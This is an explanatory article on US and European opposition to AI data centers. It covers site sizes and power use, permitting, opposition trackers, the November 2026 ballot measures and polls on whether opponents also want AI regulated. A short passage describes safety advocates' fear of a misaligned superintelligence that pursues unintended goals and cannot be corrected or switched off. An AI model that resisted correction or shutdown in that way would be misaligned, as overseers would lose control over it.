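# Opposition to data centers, environmental groups and the case for an alliance with AI safety advocates

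## What is an AI data center, and why does it matter to people worried about advanced AI?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers that companies use mainly to train or run AI models. Data centers are not new, and many just store files and host websites. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) cites an industry count of more than 4,200 in the United States in late 2025. AI data centers use far more electricity in the same space, and the newest sites are much bigger. In 2025 and 2026, residents across the country fought to keep them out, mostly over electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have taken an interest in those fights because companies use the same data centers to build the models these people fear.

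### What it contains and what it draws from its surroundings

The basic unit of an AI data center is the rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's standard AI rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of calculations side by side. Its processors draw over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Operators pack the chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, but fans cannot remove heat fast enough from chips packed this closely. Instead, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the server room.

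The amount of water a data center consumes depends on how it releases heat outdoors. A cooling tower consumes water by evaporating it. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over refrigerator coils, which saves most of that water but uses more electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate, averaged across cooling methods, that a 100-megawatt site may consume roughly 190,000 gallons a day on site and another 340,000 elsewhere.

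*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) explains that most sites buy their electricity from the local utility. Others contract with a particular power plant or build one next to the servers, usually one that burns natural gas. Across data centers of all kinds, the computers use about half the electricity and cooling uses about 40 percent. Epoch AI estimates that overhead is lower at large AI sites, where cooling and other uses add 20 to 50 percent to the electricity the computers draw.

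Data centers have many diesel generators for outages. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) reports almost 40 at a single building in northern Virginia, which the operator said it runs only for backup and occasional tests. The plans for one Anthropic site list 238. Little else is visible from the road except a windowless warehouse, some substations and the cooling equipment.

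Data centers have changed most in acreage. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) describes data centers from before the AI boom as single buildings in cities, each with 100,000 to 300,000 square feet. New campuses can have millions of square feet spread over hundreds or thousands of acres. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres.

### How big is 50 megawatts, 300 megawatts or a gigawatt?

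People in the industry describe a site by its power, the rate at which it can use electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. The Congressional Research Service estimates that 100 MW, running all year, matches the electricity use of about 80,000 US households. The household figures below scale that estimate, and the city comparisons use Epoch AI's figures.

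| Site | Households with the same use | Compared with a city |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | about 40,000 | Albany, New York |
| 300 MW | about 240,000 | a little over a third of San Diego |
| 1 GW | about 800,000 | Seattle, or somewhat more than San Diego |

The two comparisons don't match exactly because a city's total also includes its offices, shops and factories. Both also slightly overstate the data center's electricity use, since these sites typically average only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

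Industry analysts define a hyperscale data center as one with at least 5,000 servers and 100 MW of power capacity, though people use the term loosely for anything from tens of megawatts to thousands. The largest AI site now running, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 MW for its computers alone, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

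Headlines about such sites can overstate their average power use. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) compared the Wisconsin campus with a city that averages about 2.4 GW. On the newer estimate, with a normal allowance for cooling, the campus could draw up to about 2.7 GW. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of that maximum, it would average somewhat less than Los Angeles, though a single customer would still be using nearly as much power as the country's second-largest city.

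### Training, inference and compute

Companies build a model by training it to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, while a program adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Inference is running the finished model for users. Compute is the computing power used for training or inference, and frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release.

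For years, companies could consistently build stronger models by using more compute to train larger models on more data. The compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. But compute has become a weaker guide to a model's ability, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains. Developers used to use 90 to 99 percent of training compute in the first stage, pre-training, so the amount used there was a decent guide to ability. They now get large gains from later stages too, for instance by training a model to reason at length or to learn from another model's outputs.

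The compute used to run a model after training also matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how much text AI agents had to process and generate before one of them solved a given task. Tasks that would take a person longer required more text, so a low limit on this text can hide what a model is able to do.

However, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for much of the recent jump in ability, and that a model can reach a higher level with the same compute or less. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports his post. Compute is still a main input, and a company with more of it can try more ideas and serve more users, but the amount of compute is no longer a reliable measure of how capable a model will be.

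### Why some people want to slow it down

AI safety advocates are people and groups who work mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Their central fear is a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or switch off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, name human extinction as one possible result, and also warn of geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. People inside AI companies share some of these fears. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief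 science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself in a runaway loop without human oversight.

Scher and colleagues want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more cautiously that societies should make sure they can restrain AI when safety requires it, and that even limited or temporary success could help a good deal. It also acknowledges that the trade-offs are real.

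AI data centers are hard to build quietly. The Abilene site took about two years and a few thousand construction workers. The cooling equipment alone is large enough to see in satellite images. Every site also needs someone's permission, so some safety advocates see construction as a place to slow frontier AI. Others doubt it would work. One LessWrong post, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, guesses that a year-long freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only months, because existing data centers would keep running.

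### Who can say no

A developer needs permission from several bodies to build a data center in the United States, and often applies to them at the same time. These bodies differ a lot in their power to refuse.

Cities and counties control zoning, the local rules on what can be built where, and it gives residents their most direct say. In many places approval is "by right", meaning that a project that meets the zoning criteria is approved automatically, according to *Establish Conditional Use Permits* by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Where the code requires a special permit, or the land needs rezoning, officials can attach conditions or refuse. *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart from the Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning and one or two months for the building permit.

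Local governments can also ban data centers outright or impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to permits or construction. The weakness of both measures is that a developer can relocate a project that one place has refused. After resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, a developer moved one project just over the state line. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* points out that the project still affected the same people's air and water.

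The electricity connection is harder to refuse. States gave utilities local monopolies, and in return the utilities must serve everyone and get a state regulator's approval for their prices. So utilities usually delay data centers instead of refusing them. If a new site would strain the grid on the hottest afternoons or coldest nights, it must wait for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center does. A utility can also pause connections outright, as AEP Ohio did for new data centers until July 2025.

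State regulators also help decide who pays. In Minnesota, a data center needs approved connection and service agreements before it can connect to the grid, according to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*. Ratepayers, the customers who pay the utility's regulated prices, also have a stake. Some states and utilities use a large-load tariff, a set of terms that makes very big customers cover the costs they cause. States have less control over wholesale markets because federal regulators oversee most of the rules. In some regions, these markets include a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available during peak demand.

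State environmental agencies review a data center's air pollution and water use. Backup generators alone can make an air permit necessary. In Utah the threshold is 5 tons a year of a common pollutant, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft permit, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026). A Utah site that buys water from an existing supplier mostly avoids state review of its water rights, but one that develops its own supply does not. An agency can withhold a permit if a project fails the agency's standards, but a council has more freedom to refuse a rezoning. Minnesota also requires an environmental review, which doesn't approve the project but must be finished before any permits can be issued. The federal government has a small role unless the project involves something like federal land or a nuclear plant.

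Tax terms are the only item here that a developer can legally do without. Local governments negotiate property tax breaks, and state legislatures write sales tax exemptions. For example, New Albany, Ohio, gave one data center a 15-year, 100 percent property tax abatement in return for community benefits (National League of Cities, 2025). Officials who refuse such a deal may lose the project to a town that offers one. Critics ask what the public gets for the money, and Goldman and Rapp cite a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center.

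A state can also act on many projects at once. New York became the first to do so in 2026, with an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, 2026).

### Three groups and one kind of building

The residents, local groups and officials who oppose data centers want them kept out of their area or built on terms that protect their bills, water, air and quiet. Environmental organizations want less pollution and less strain on water and the climate wherever data centers are built. More than 200 environmental groups have called for a national moratorium until regulations are in place. AI safety advocates want the most capable models to advance no faster than people can make them safe.

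A halt to construction could serve all three for a while. But if a data center moves to Texas instead, the neighborhood it leaves may have everything it asked for, while safety advocates have gained at most a delay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI company employees joining a campaign for a slowdown that AI skeptics, academics and local data center opponents once led. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of these employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking Washington to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Can people who object to data centers work with people who object to the AI that companies develop in them?

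## Who opposes data centers locally, and what have they stopped?

Most data center opponents started by opposing a specific project near their homes, and the early fights resembled ordinary zoning disputes. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board cancelled it a month later. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported a data center for Amazon. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first broad survey of the opposition in the United States, reports both cases and describes the motives as mostly local: utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space.

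### From zoning disputes to hundreds of moratoria

By March 2025, Data Center Watch had found 142 groups opposing data centers in 24 states, 42 of them in Virginia. Virginia has more than 550 data centers, more than any other state, according to the legislation tracker MultiState. Opponents there organized early, and in 2023 environmental, conservation and homeowners' groups founded the Data Center Reform Coalition, which now coordinates 41 organizations in Northern Virginia. Elsewhere, most groups were a handful of neighbors with a petition and no legal status, who wrote letters and spoke at public meetings. Some had help from local chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club, which can pay for staff and lawsuits.

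A year later there were far more groups. A June article in Fortune (2026) counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 after the first three months of 2026. By the second quarter there were 843, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Some of this growth may come from wider searching, since the first survey covered only the 28 states where the biggest cloud companies were planning sites of 50 MW or more. But petitions also grew. Those that Data Center Watch had found by March 2025 had about 31,000 signatures in total. In the second quarter of 2026, a single petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

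Local governments responded mainly with moratoria. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) reported that dozens of them in North Carolina passed one in the six months before June 2026. Some officials there said they needed time because their planning rules could not deal with modern data centers. A town may use the pause to write rules under which it will later approve a project, so a moratorium is not necessarily a refusal. In June 2026, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) described it as the first such ban in the state.

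By the summer, many places were acting before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several:

- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031, citing its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a specific project.
- Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months after developers approached neighboring communities.
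- Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion hyperscale data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

In the last two cases, officials were reacting to events in neighboring communities. Developers can relocate, so a fight in one community gives those nearby a reason to prepare.

By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That number may be too high, because *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), an op-ed published two weeks later, gives almost the same figure for places that "have enacted or are considering" a moratorium. If that wording is accurate, some of those places had no rule in force. Either way, the figure includes both pauses of a few months and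 permanent bans.

### How many projects have they stopped?

Most of the figures in the press come from two trackers, Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It collects local news, government filings, petitions and social media posts, and sells detailed reports on the political risks to data center projects. Heatmap Pro is a data service of Heatmap, a climate and energy publication. Neither is part of the opposition, but both sell information about these conflicts, which gives them some reason to find a lot of them.

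Trackers of data center opposition count different things. Heatmap Pro's best-known figures cover only projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. There were two such cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. Fortune reported in May 2026 that more than 20 further cancellations followed in the first three months of that year.

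Data Center Watch uses a broader definition that counts both blocked and delayed projects. A project is blocked when local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and delayed when opposition, a lawsuit or a long review has upset the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. *Q1 2026* reports that opponents disrupted at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, roughly matching the scale of all of 2025. The total fell to 45 in the second quarter.

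A third tracker, Relae, counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, about twice as many as in the quarter before (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, values them at $64 billion, apparently using the same count. That happens to equal the total in Data Center Watch's first report, which covered different projects. Johnson puts the total since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

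| Tracker | Period | Projects | Planned investment | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | about two years to March 2025 | 6 blocked, others delayed | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
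| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | at least 25 | – | Cancelled |
| Heatmap Pro | January to early October 2026 | – | over $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The $260 billion comes from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap reviewed public records and financial information and concluded that opposition had cost developers much more than people had realized. Its figure for cancellations alone is larger than Data Center Watch's total for blocked and delayed projects in the first half of the year, though Heatmap's figure covers three more months. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some projects twice.

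A project counted as delayed may still be moving forward. More than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects in the first report was one development, the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in at least three lawsuits. Two other projects on the list had already won important votes. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a 300 MW campus by three votes to two, and the Fort Worth city council approved the zoning for another project after its zoning commission had voted against it. Both projects still needed something else, such as a new substation or an approved site plan, and opponents hoped to stop them at that stage.

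A blocked project can also come back. The largest blocked project in the same report was a $14 billion plan near Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to its height, noise and strain on local resources. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal in a different location as a separate project, so the first plan still counts toward the $18 billion total for blocked projects. Without it, the total for that period would be only about $4 billion. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a plan and three months later proposed a smaller building on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning.

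It is also hard to know how much of a project's delay opponents caused. Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming opposition alone, because projects also depend on power, incentives and the market. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because power and grid equipment were scarce. A company tired of waiting for its utility might withdraw when residents complain, even if their opposition isn't the main reason.

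Most planned data centers in the United States don't meet organized resistance. In January 2026, residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. About 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled. Bisnow also points out that cancellations have increased partly because there are more proposals. I'd put more weight on the 40 percent figure than on any of the dollar totals, which count money that companies planned to spend over several years and may still spend elsewhere.

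### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

Voters sided against data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures decided in the midterm elections. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

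*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data center development. Several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote, including those in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton. However, these results don't show how a random American town would vote. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organized.

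Not all of the 40 were bans, either. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua in Ohio banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 MW. A proposed statewide ban had the same threshold, and its supporters needed 413,488 valid signatures by July to put it on the November ballot. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so the results did not bind officials.

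News reports disagree about how many states voted on data centers. Trapnell and Mahoney count ten, as does Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. The ten are California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen and links to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. That list covers the whole year, and an early version included Michigan, which is not one of the ten. Most likely, thirteen states voted on data centers at some point in 2026, ten of them on November 3.

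### Who the opponents are

Conserve Ohio, a grassroots movement with supporters in both parties, backed ten of the Ohio measures. Each proposed changing a city or village charter to restrict hyperscale data centers, and all ten passed. Residents in some of these places were already fighting a project, while others had watched neighboring communities and wanted rules in place before a project reached them. Jessica Baker, one of the movement's founders, told Ruddock that the margins should show the state how few people want these sites.

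In August 2026, the city council of Jefferson, a small city in East Texas, voted unanimously to oppose data center development. The vote followed an order from Greg Abbott, the state's Republican governor, that paused new grid connections and called for an audit. In its resolution, the council raised questions about utilities, public safety and the local economy, and asked for further study. The resolution was milder than the Ohio measures because it did not ban anything.

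In Charlotte, North Carolina, members of the far-left Party for Socialism and Liberation went door to door near a data center under construction and found that many residents had never heard of it. They started a petition and held demonstrations with other community groups. In June 2026, the city council unanimously approved a 150-day moratorium.

Lochbuie, Colorado, took up the issue of data centers because of water. Its mayor, Jamie Jeffrey, proposed a five-year moratorium, and the public meeting on it drew the largest crowd Jeffrey had ever seen there. After the moratorium passed, the neighboring city of Brighton announced a proposal for a data center. Lochbuie residents expected to live with its traffic, lights and noise but had no vote on it. People in Brighton objected too, and the developer withdrew. Brighton's council then voted to advance a one-year moratorium.

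Some of the opposition also builds on an older tradition. Mahoney traces much of the current struggle to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution from xAI's data center and the lack of public oversight. These groups see the site as another case of a company polluting a Black neighborhood, and they want a say in whether such facilities are built there.

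Data Center Watch's first report found that 55 percent of the elected officials who had publicly opposed a large project in their district were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Developers have put most of the big projects in Republican states, so the split doesn't mean Republicans are more opposed in general. Republicans tend to object more to tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democrats more to pollution and the effect on natural resources.

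A few people turned to violence over data centers in 2026, but the great majority of opponents have used hearings, petitions, lawsuits and elections.

### What they object to besides bills and water

Noise comes up in nearly every dispute because cooling equipment runs day and night. People also object to losing farmland and open country, which quieter equipment would not solve. In Culpeper County, Virginia, opponents fought a 426-acre rezoning near a Civil War battlefield. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres that Amazon owned and perhaps return the land to agricultural use.

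Secrecy makes these fights worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep a company's name or the terms of a deal from the public during negotiations. Residents may then learn about a project only shortly before a vote, and they tend to wonder what else officials have agreed to. Some states have begun to restrict these agreements, according to Data Center Watch.

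Tax breaks anger people who otherwise have little interest in zoning. Ruddock cites an estimate by Good Jobs First, a group that studies subsidies, that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed who was closing their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

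Opponents also complain that data centers create few local jobs. Jeffrey argues that most of the work is temporary construction and that much of it goes to people from elsewhere. Even the US Chamber of Commerce's figure for local jobs is low, so the complaint is fairly well supported. Supporters can answer that a data center also pays property tax and places little demand on local schools, but this argument is much weaker where the town has waived the tax.

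### Has the opposition stayed bipartisan?

Teirstein and Yoder reported in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (June 2026) that majorities of both parties opposed AI data centers in their own area, a rare point of agreement that some experts doubted would last. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, was urging state lawmakers to regulate the industry aggressively, while New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had not yet said whether she would sign a moratorium that her legislature had passed.

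The parties diverged somewhat during the campaign. In September, President Trump said that communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Democrats campaigned on the issue in several important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Ruddock lists Democrats in Texas, Georgia, Michigan and Maine among November's winners who had campaigned against data centers or for tighter rules. Democrats also took control of Georgia's utility commission. Groups friendly to the industry spent millions on the elections with little success.

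Voters in these races were also worried about the cost of living and corruption, as Ruddock acknowledges, so the results don't show that data centers decided them. In September, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that a position on data centers consistently wins or loses elections, and noted that states under both parties were still passing restrictions.

The local measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centers. In most of these towns, a campaign could not easily reach 70 percent with one party's voters, so many Republicans must have voted for restrictions on the same day that Democrats were running on the issue. As of early December, the opposition still looks bipartisan among voters, but less so among national politicians. One month is too short to tell whether Republican officials will side with their president or with the people who come to their meetings.

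### Resistance in Europe

European campaigners have also started to act together, though the American movement is still further along. In early November 2026, *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (Hale, 2026) reported on protests across the continent. The slogan is about pollution and doesn't mention AI. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch expanded its coverage in 2026 to Europe, Australia and South Africa, where opponents raise many of the same complaints about project approvals, electricity and water.

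## Do people who oppose data centers also want AI regulated?

In 2026, polls found that most Americans would not want a data center near them. Most also think that AI is moving too fast or needs more regulation. Pollsters usually report these views separately, so it is hard to tell how many people hold both.

### How many people would accept one nearby?

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that 71 percent of adults in a March survey opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nearby nuclear power plant. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants in similar words since 2001, and opposition has never been higher than 63 percent.

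Heatmap found even more opposition in August, when 75 percent of 2,045 registered voters said they would oppose a new data center near where they live. Most of these opponents felt strongly, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that a Heatmap poll a year earlier found 44 percent in support and 42 percent opposed.

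Other polls are less lopsided. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found 65 percent opposed, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found 61 percent. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports only 46 percent opposed in a poll by the consulting group Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit whose president defends data centers as essential infrastructure.

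| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Oppose one nearby | Support one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | US adults | 71% | about a quarter |
| UVA National Security Institute | published June | more than 3,200 US adults | 65% | less than 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June and July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap | August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | – |
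| Public First and ITIF | published August | Americans | 46% | 26% |

Some of the difference between the polls probably comes from their answer options. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25 percent did, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey either favored or opposed one. Support is low in all of these polls. Even in the poll with the least opposition, a data center ranked last among ten possible projects, below a power plant, and 49 percent would rather leave nearby land empty than have a data center on it.

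Few of these people live near a data center. Only 23 percent of Americans think there might be one near their home, including 8 percent who are sure, according to Fortune (2026). The Pew Research Center found in April that people near an existing or planned site had much the same views as everyone else, as Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports.

Republicans are less opposed to data centers than Democrats, though usually still opposed. In the Annenberg survey, 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents opposed a data center in their area. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports that Texas Republicans were almost evenly divided in June, with 44 percent against and 42 percent in favor. In August, The Inquirer (2026), the New York Times and Siena University asked 760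 likely voters in Pennsylvania whether the United States should build AI data centers at all. Six in ten said no, but just over half of Republicans said yes.

### Why two majorities may not be one bloc

AI itself is also unpopular. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

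Together, these numbers and Gallup's give only a range for how many people want both fewer data centers and slower AI. If 70 percent of people oppose a nearby data center and 64 percent think AI is moving too fast, at least 34 percent must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 134 percent. At most 64 percent, or about two-thirds, could hold both. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be about 45 percent. In general, if *a* percent hold one view and *b* percent hold another, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

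The share of data center opponents who also want AI regulated could be anywhere from just under half to about nine in ten. Separate polls on the two issues can't narrow that range, and an alliance would look very different at one end than at the other.

### What surveys that asked about both have found

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people about both issues and found that 61 percent opposed a local data center and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The release gives the two results separately, but together they imply that between 29 and 61 percent held both views.

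Among Democrats, 69 percent opposed a local data center and 80 percent wanted more regulation of AI, so at least 49 percent must hold both views. Among Republicans, the figures were 54 and 58 percent, so the overlap could be as low as 12 percent. It is probably a good deal higher, but these results alone don't rule out the possibility that most Republican opponents of data centers are content with how little the government regulates AI.

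Annenberg published one direct comparison, between opposition to data centers and how often people use AI. Among people who never used AI, 54 percent expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. If opposition to data centers came mainly from pessimism about AI, heavy users should oppose them less. The difference was small, with 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of heavy users opposed.

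By contrast, Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports a survey with ITIF in which people who believe AI is bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers. They also tended to be more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap was far wider for data centers. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) describes a similar link in a survey of 6,872 registered voters, whose views of data centers were closely tied to their views of AI.

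In Texas, the groups most opposed to data centers were also the most pessimistic about AI. Henson reports that 62 percent of rural voters opposed a data center in their community and 55 percent expected AI to hurt the economy. Among urban voters, the figures were 45 and 36 percent. This is weaker evidence because the rural voters who oppose data centers may not be the same ones who worry about AI.

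So the two views seem to go together, and the share of Annenberg respondents who hold both is probably above the 41 percent expected if the views were unrelated. None of these surveys gives the actual figure.

Wanting AI regulated can also mean several things. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, and people were most negative about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Someone with those worries may want a privacy law and have no opinion about superintelligence. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is closer to what AI safety advocates care about, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" without wanting much done about it.

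### Is the backlash really about AI?

Some people who study these polls think data centers have become a stand-in for AI. Brookings calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Residents can't easily stop a company from releasing a new model, but they can object when the company needs a local permit. Seb Wride, who leads research at Public First, told Route Fifty that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general, as well as worries about water and energy.

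Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact and is also worried about catastrophic risk, disagrees. In *I think the data center backlash is mostly about data centers*, Masley argues that the reasons people give for their anger are the real ones. When Gallup asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent each for water and energy. Between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI. The exact share is unclear because Gallup counted negative views of AI and specific concerns about it separately, and some people may have expressed both. A Fox News poll in July that asked for people's primary reason had similar results.

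Masley also considers whether people are using data centers to punish the companies that build them. Amazon's warehouses are popular, which doesn't fit this explanation well, since they would be an obvious target. But one of the polls Masley cites found that an AI data center is less popular than an ordinary one. This could reflect dislike of AI, or just that AI data centers are bigger. Masley admits that the conclusion is convenient for someone who has spent a lot of time correcting claims about water and electricity.

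The main weakness of this argument is that people don't always volunteer everything that influences them. The UVA National Security Institute asked an open question too, and opponents mostly wrote about water, resources and the environment. But it also asked people how much each of five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgment. Close to 80 percent of opponents said all five had. People may agree too readily with whatever is on a list, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two results.

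Experiments are more useful here because they don't rely on people knowing their own motives, and one shows that dislike of AI does reduce support for data centers. In October 2025, Ohio Northern University (2025) asked half of 1,638 Ohio adults about "data centers" and the other half about "AI centers". Net support (the share in favor minus the share against) was +10 points for data centers and −6 for AI centers. On balance, respondents also expected data centers to have a slightly positive effect on public safety and AI centers to have a clearly negative one.

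When the same university polled Ohioans again a year later, 55 percent opposed data centers in the state and 22 percent supported them, according to The VW Independent's *ONU poll addresses data center expansion* (2026). Net support for "data centers" had fallen by 43 points, far more than the 16 points by which the word "AI" had reduced it. Part of the fall may have happened because people learned over the year that the new data centers were for AI, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

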